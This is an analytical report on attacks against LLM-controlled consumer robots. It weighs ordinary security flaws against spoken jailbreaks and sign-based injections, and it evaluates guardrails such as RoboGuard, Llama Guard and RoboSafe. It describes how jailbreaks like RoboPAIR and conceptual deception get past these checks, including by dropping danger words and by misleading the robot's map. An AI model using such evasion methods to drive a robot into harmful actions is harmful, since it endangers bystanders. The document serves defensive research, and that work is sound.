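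A prankster only needs the robot to react visibly. The Ecovacs attackers apparently used the owners' accounts, but someone standing in front of a talking robot in a shop could try a jailbreak in seconds. People who do this for fun would rarely make the news or appear in a security database, so there may already have been more spoken jailbreaks than have been recorded. Strangers who are not near the robot are much more likely to use ordinary flaws, since a jailbreak is useless until they can get words to the model.

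The most common kind of attack may not cause the most injuries, so forecasting break-ins is not enough to forecast injuries. As an invented example, suppose spies hack into 1,000 robots and each intrusion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone, perhaps because the robot moves unexpectedly. The expected number of injuries is 0.1. If only ten attackers set out to hurt someone and one in ten succeeds, the expected number is 1.

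An attacker who wants to injure a particular person has to know where that person is and control a heavy, fast or sharp robot at the right moment. In the Yarbo demonstration, an ordinary security flaw made all of this possible. On a humanoid, the radio remote or root access would be the most direct way to get similar control.

Attacks on language models have produced comparable incidents only in laboratories. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes how Binghamton University researchers made a robot attack a plastic hand with a plastic knife, but they had tampered with the model beforehand rather than jailbroken it. With current robots, a jailbreak seems more likely to injure someone by accident than on purpose, for example if a prankster orders a sudden movement too close to a bystander.

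Humanoids have already hurt people without any attacker. Newsbeast mentions a Unitree robot that kicked the man operating it, and another robot that slapped a child when a dance demonstration went wrong.

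## Do ordinary exploits make jailbreak research beside the point?

The known break-ins by strangers, such as the Ecovacs takeovers, apparently relied on ordinary flaws, and nobody has documented a malicious jailbreak of a consumer robot. Someone might conclude that research on jailbreaking robots is wasted effort. The argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers use the easiest route that achieves their aim.
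2. On today's consumer robots, that route is an ordinary security flaw.
3. A well-behaved language model cannot stop an intruder who has root access.
4. Effort should therefore go into basic security rather than into making models resist jailbreaks.

Huang and colleagues come closest to this position in print. They write that "even a perfectly aligned AI model cannot compensate for fragile cryptography", but they don't take the fourth step. They want makers to do more than align the model, but their remedies still include equally strict safety training in every language. They also recommend separating the robot's conversation from its motors, so that a jailbreak can't make it move.

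Robey and colleagues argue that jailbreak research should continue. They say published attacks on chatbots led directly to stronger defences, and they expect the same for robots. Because harm from a robot depends on its surroundings, they think defending robots will require new filters designed for physical safety, and that nobody will build these without knowing how the attacks work.

### What the premises support

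The third premise is true, since an intruder with root access can bypass the model altogether.

The first two premises hold for attackers who have a choice of routes. A stranger with a laptop and a published Bluetooth exploit has little reason to jailbreak the robot's language model. But the easiest route depends on what the attacker can reach, and some attackers can reach only the model.

Basic security work and jailbreak research mostly don't compete for the same effort, though the argument also assumes they do. Engineers have known for decades how to give each device its own key or check a server's certificate. Unitree needs engineering time for these repairs, not new research, so the Go2's basic security would not improve if a university group stopped studying jailbreaks.

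The argument is therefore good advice for a robot maker deciding what to repair next month, but weaker advice for researchers, whose results may take years to reach products. By then, robots may have fewer ordinary flaws, and language models may control more of what the robots do.

### Harmful orders through the proper channel

Even if Unitree had fixed every ordinary flaw in the Go2, the reworded requests from the 2024 experiment would probably still have worked, because they went through the official app to the official model. Encryption would have protected the order on its way to the robot, but the order would have been just as harmful.

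Jailbreaking a robot with one owner matters less than it seems, since the owner can already steer it by hand. Jailbreaks matter more in a shop, hotel or hospital, where a robot has to take requests from strangers. A password check can't prevent them there, because visitors are meant to use the robot and the check can't distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones.

Part of this problem is still ordinary access control. The title of *AuthGuard-R* (2026) refers to "safety-compliant mission hijacking", in which someone diverts a robot with orders that break no safety rule. For example, a thief could call a robot to the front door. Refusal training can't prevent this, so the robot has to check whether the person giving the order is entitled to give it.

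Other attackers leave text or objects where the robot will see them, without speaking to it. Better Bluetooth security would not stop these attacks. Researchers have misled several models with printed signs, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a set of tests called Shawshank, which uses cues in the surroundings instead of explicit malicious instructions. Shawshank's attacks succeeded 2.5 times as often as BadRobot's spoken ones.

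The number of such attackers is unknown. This reply shows that ordinary security leaves a gap, but it doesn't show that many people will exploit it.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Once Unitree's server began checking who owned a G1, a stranger with a free account could no longer get the robot's key, no matter how they worded the request. Jailbreaks have no comparable fix. Training can make a model refuse more often, but nobody can yet show that it will refuse every wording of a harmful request.

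Some researchers therefore check the model's plan before the robot carries it out. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe a program called RoboGuard that does this in four steps:

1. Before the robot goes into use, its designer writes safety rules in ordinary language and describes the robot's functions. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
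2. As the robot moves, its mapping software updates a list of places, objects and people, with the paths between them.
3. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, works out what the rules mean on the current map. It writes the result in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, eventually or never happen.
4. RoboGuard translates the proposed plan into the same notation and tests it step by step. If the plan obeys the rules, the robot carries it out. If not, RoboGuard substitutes one that does.

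The separate requirements combine into a single formula:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Each φ comes from one of the designer's rules, and ∧ means "and". For example, if a person is standing in region 2, one requirement might be G ¬goto(region_2), where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". The robot may then go anywhere except region 2.

This approach can handle innocent-sounding requests that lead to plans that are dangerous given what is on the current map, which refusal training can't do. In one test, the researchers told a robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody yet, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a requirement that kept the robot away from them.

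Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies φ_safe, but not that φ_safe covers every danger. That depends on the second model's judgement. Some tests required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the second model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in an office setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. A user can't talk to the second model, but someone could still mislead it by fooling the camera or the mapping software. RoboGuard is therefore better protected against spoken jailbreaks than against a deceptive object or sign.

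### How well RoboGuard works

In the main simulated test, Ravichandran and colleagues tried 70 harmful requests in each of three kinds of surroundings, for 210 trials per attack. RoboPAIR got an unsafe plan through in 92.3% of trials when the planner was unguarded and in 2.3% with RoboGuard. The second figure is consistent with the "under 2.5%" and "below 3%" in the paper's summaries.

Those summaries don't hold for better-informed attackers. When RoboPAIR could test attacks on the guarded system, it succeeded in 2.5% of trials with access to only inputs and outputs, and in 5.2% with access to the map and RoboGuard's internal requirements as well. The robot still completed all its safe tasks.

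The researchers also tested RoboPAIR attacks on a real Jackal. All 35 worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it, but with so few trials, the true success rate against RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%.

A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts would be

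1 − (1 − 0.023)³⁰ ≈ 50%

Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again, and bystanders might notice someone making 30 strange requests. But once the maker fixes a missing ownership check on a server, repeated attempts can't exploit it.

Two other teams have since tested RoboGuard, with weaker results. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model designed for robots. They showed it a picture with each request and tested only whether it would accept, so no robot moved. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* used GPT-4o in a household simulator and counted an attack as successful if the harm occurred in the simulation. The table shows how often RoboPAIR succeeded in each test.

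| Test | Measure of success | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulated | Unsafe plan | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, real Jackal | Unsafe behaviour | 100% | 0% |
| Yeke and colleagues, 90 harmful requests | Model accepts the request | 81.1% | 31.1% |
| *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails*, household tasks | Harm occurs in the simulator | 49.7% | 29.4% |

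RoboGuard prevented about 98% of the successful attacks in its developers' simulation, 62% in the second team's test and 41% in the third's. The measures differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is large enough to matter. Two of RoboGuard's developers, Ravichandran and Robey, also led the work on RoboPAIR, and they tested the guardrail on the kind of robot and tasks they knew best.

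Yeke and colleagues found that one reason for the failures was that RoboGuard can check only what appears in the plan, and words such as "boiling" or "violently" sometimes disappeared when the request was turned into a list of robot functions. A plan to hand someone a cup of boiling water could then look the same as a plan to hand them a cup. Household dangers may also be harder to express on a map than the dangers in the original tests, many of which depended on where the robot went.

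In the same test, RoboGuard had no effect on conceptual deception, an attack that rewrites a harmful request in innocent words. The attack succeeded 94.4% of the time with or without RoboGuard. In the household simulator, though, RoboGuard cut the harm from this attack from 32.4% to 15.8%. A plan that the robot carries out may give the guardrail more information than a yes-or-no answer.

### Other guardrails and their costs

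*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails* compared six guardrails on 300 harmful and 300 safe instructions. Without a guardrail, attacks caused harm in 47.7% of cases on average. The table shows the text-only versions of four of the guardrails.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Harm still occurred | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules, checked before each action | 35.6% | 63.8% |
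| RoboGuard | Rules that a model applies to the scene | 23.9% | Not stated in the text |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Trained classifier that reads the request | 20.1% | Not stated in the text |
| RoboSafe | Model-written rules, checked before each action | 5.8% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but blocked 91% of the safe instructions, so an owner would probably switch it off. *RoboSafe* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports a 5.2% success rate for a role-playing jailbreak, close to the 4.7% in the independent test. It also describes the added delay as negligible, but safe tasks took about 4.5 times as long in the independent test.

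Llama Guard offered a better balance, wrongly blocking only 2.7% of safe instructions and adding less than a second per task. When it was also given the robot's camera picture, the share of attacks it missed rose from 40.0% to 54.5%. The benchmark paper suggests that a picture full of harmless household objects makes a dangerous request look safer. This is a serious problem for robots because the danger often lies in the surroundings rather than the words.

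Sabouri's survey compares ordinary security with other robot defences using Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale from basic idea to proven product. It rates protections for a robot's communications at levels 7 to 9, and defences for the robot's perception and its operator at levels 3 to 5.

Jailbreak research can be useful even without a fix. Every guardrail in the household test reduced harm, and researchers needed working jailbreaks to discover which ones failed. A sceptic could still argue that studying a problem without a fix may not be worth the effort. The results do suggest that researchers should spend less time showing that another model can be jailbroken and more on checks outside the model.

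### Models with more authority over movement

The Go2's fixed set of functions kept the harm from a jailbreak low, but that limit may not last. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model writes a robot's control program, watches it run, repairs it and saves what works for later tasks.

This makes robots more capable. One such system, ASPIRE, raised its average success rate on a set of simulated handling tasks from 14% to 62% when it could inspect its failures and reuse saved skills. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to give models this kind of freedom.

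Letting a model write and save programs could also remove two limits on jailbreaks. The model can combine movements in ways the robot's maker never listed, and a harmful program saved in the skill library might still be there after the conversation ends. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues don't report such an attack. But DARKNAVY gained root access through the G1's chatbot, which shows what can happen when a robot runs a model's output with too few restrictions.

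Giving models more authority makes jailbreak resistance more valuable, but it also makes ordinary security more important. For example, a model that writes programs needs a sandbox to run them in, and building one is conventional security work.

### Defences that help against both routes

Some protections work regardless of how the attacker got in. The table covers the case where an intruder has root access to the robot's main computer but can't alter its other hardware.

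| Defence | Against a jailbreak or injection | Against an intruder with root access |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Fewer successes | No effect |
| Plan checker on the main computer | Fewer successes | None once the intruder removes it |
| Separate keys, ownership checks and signed firmware | No effect on requests through the proper channel | Harder to get in or stay in |
| Speed and force limits on a separate controller | Less severe harm | Less severe harm |
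| Emergency stop that cuts motor power | Someone nearby can end the attack | Someone nearby can end the attack |

Limits on movement can be more flexible than a fixed top speed. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a system that uses control barrier functions to stop a vision-language-action model from colliding with objects. In its simplest form, such a function requires

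dh/dt ≥ −αh

h is the distance left before the robot reaches its safety margin, and α sets how quickly it may use up that distance. If α is 0.5 per second, a robot with one metre left may approach at up to 0.5 metres a second, and one with 20 centimetres left at up to 0.1 metres a second. The robot slows down as it gets closer, whether the order came from its owner, a jailbroken model or an intruder.

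To withstand an intruder with root access, the calculation has to run on a separate controller. The main computer must also be unable to rewrite that controller's firmware or feed it false distances. The controller would therefore probably need its own sensors, which would raise the price of a consumer robot.

These limits don't make a robot safe in every situation. Bao and colleagues found ordinary requests that led robots into collisions despite related filters, and a limit on movement can't stop a robot from filming someone. But the limits are still worth adding, because a maker can't predict how an attacker will take control.

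### Will makers fix the ordinary flaws?

If consumer robots stay as easy to break into as the Go2 was in 2025, the second premise will remain true for most attackers. Unitree's security record is mixed. It responded much faster to UniBLEed than to UniPwn, but it has no fix for the radio link on existing G1s.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) will put more pressure on makers. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, with exceptions such as cars, medical devices and products made exclusively for defence. Consumer robot dogs and humanoids aren't among the exceptions, so the Act almost certainly covers them. It also covers a maker's cloud service if the product needs that service for one of its functions, as the Go2 does for remote control.

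The Act, as adopted in 2024, takes effect in stages:

- **From 11 September 2026,** a maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Makers must also report severe security incidents.
- **From 11 December 2027,** makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorised access, and provide security updates. The support period must normally last at least five years.

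A maker that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that import robots into the EU must check that the maker has met its obligations, so a maker in China can't avoid the rules by having no European office.

A Bluetooth key shared by every robot, or a default password like the Go2's, would be hard to reconcile with the 2027 requirements. But those requirements don't apply to robots sold before the deadline unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty does cover older robots, but on the available evidence it wouldn't have applied to UniPwn or UniBLEed, because only researchers are known to have exploited them.

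The Act is less clear about jailbreaks. Its definition of a vulnerability is broad and might cover a weakness that lets a sign hijack a stranger's robot. But exploitation counts as active only if a malicious actor does it without the system owner's permission, so an owner who jailbreaks his own robot wouldn't trigger a report. The detailed requirements cover access, data and updates, but not which orders a robot should refuse. The Act will therefore probably reduce ordinary flaws faster than jailbreaks, at least in Europe.

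### The ranking on a well-secured robot

A talking robot dog could have its own cryptographic keys, no default password, signed firmware, a cloud service that checks ownership, and a language model that can't run system commands. Judging by its maker's documents, Spot may already have several of these protections.

Published exploits such as UniPwn wouldn't work on this robot. An attacker would have to find a new flaw, which would probably take far longer than finding a new jailbreak. The table shows how this would probably affect each attacker's choice.

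| Attacker | Go2 or G1 as sold in 2025 | Well-secured robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the internet | Cloud flaw or stolen password | Stolen password |
| Person in radio range who can't talk to the robot | Published Bluetooth exploit | New flaw, at high cost |
| Visitor who can talk to the robot | Published exploit or spoken request | Spoken request |
| Author of a sign | Injection, if the robot acts on text it sees | The same |
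| Owner | The app | The app |

The order in which a maker fixes things also affects how much each repair achieves. Suppose 100 people want to hijack a robot. Eighty can exploit its ordinary flaws, and 30 of those can also talk to it. The other 20 can only talk to it or show it text. If the maker first made the model impossible to jailbreak, that would stop only those 20. If it fixed the ordinary flaws first, that would stop 50, because the 30 who can also talk to the robot would switch to a jailbreak.

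On these numbers, the maker should fix the software first. Fixing the model after that stops the remaining 50 people, whereas fixing it first would stop only 20, so better ordinary security makes jailbreak resistance more valuable.

The ranking of attacks by how much control they give would change less. A new flaw that gave root access would still be the most powerful attack, and a well-funded attacker might pay for one. AI tools that search for flaws could also lower the price. A visitor's jailbreak would become the more likely attack, but it would still be confined to the robot's permitted movements.
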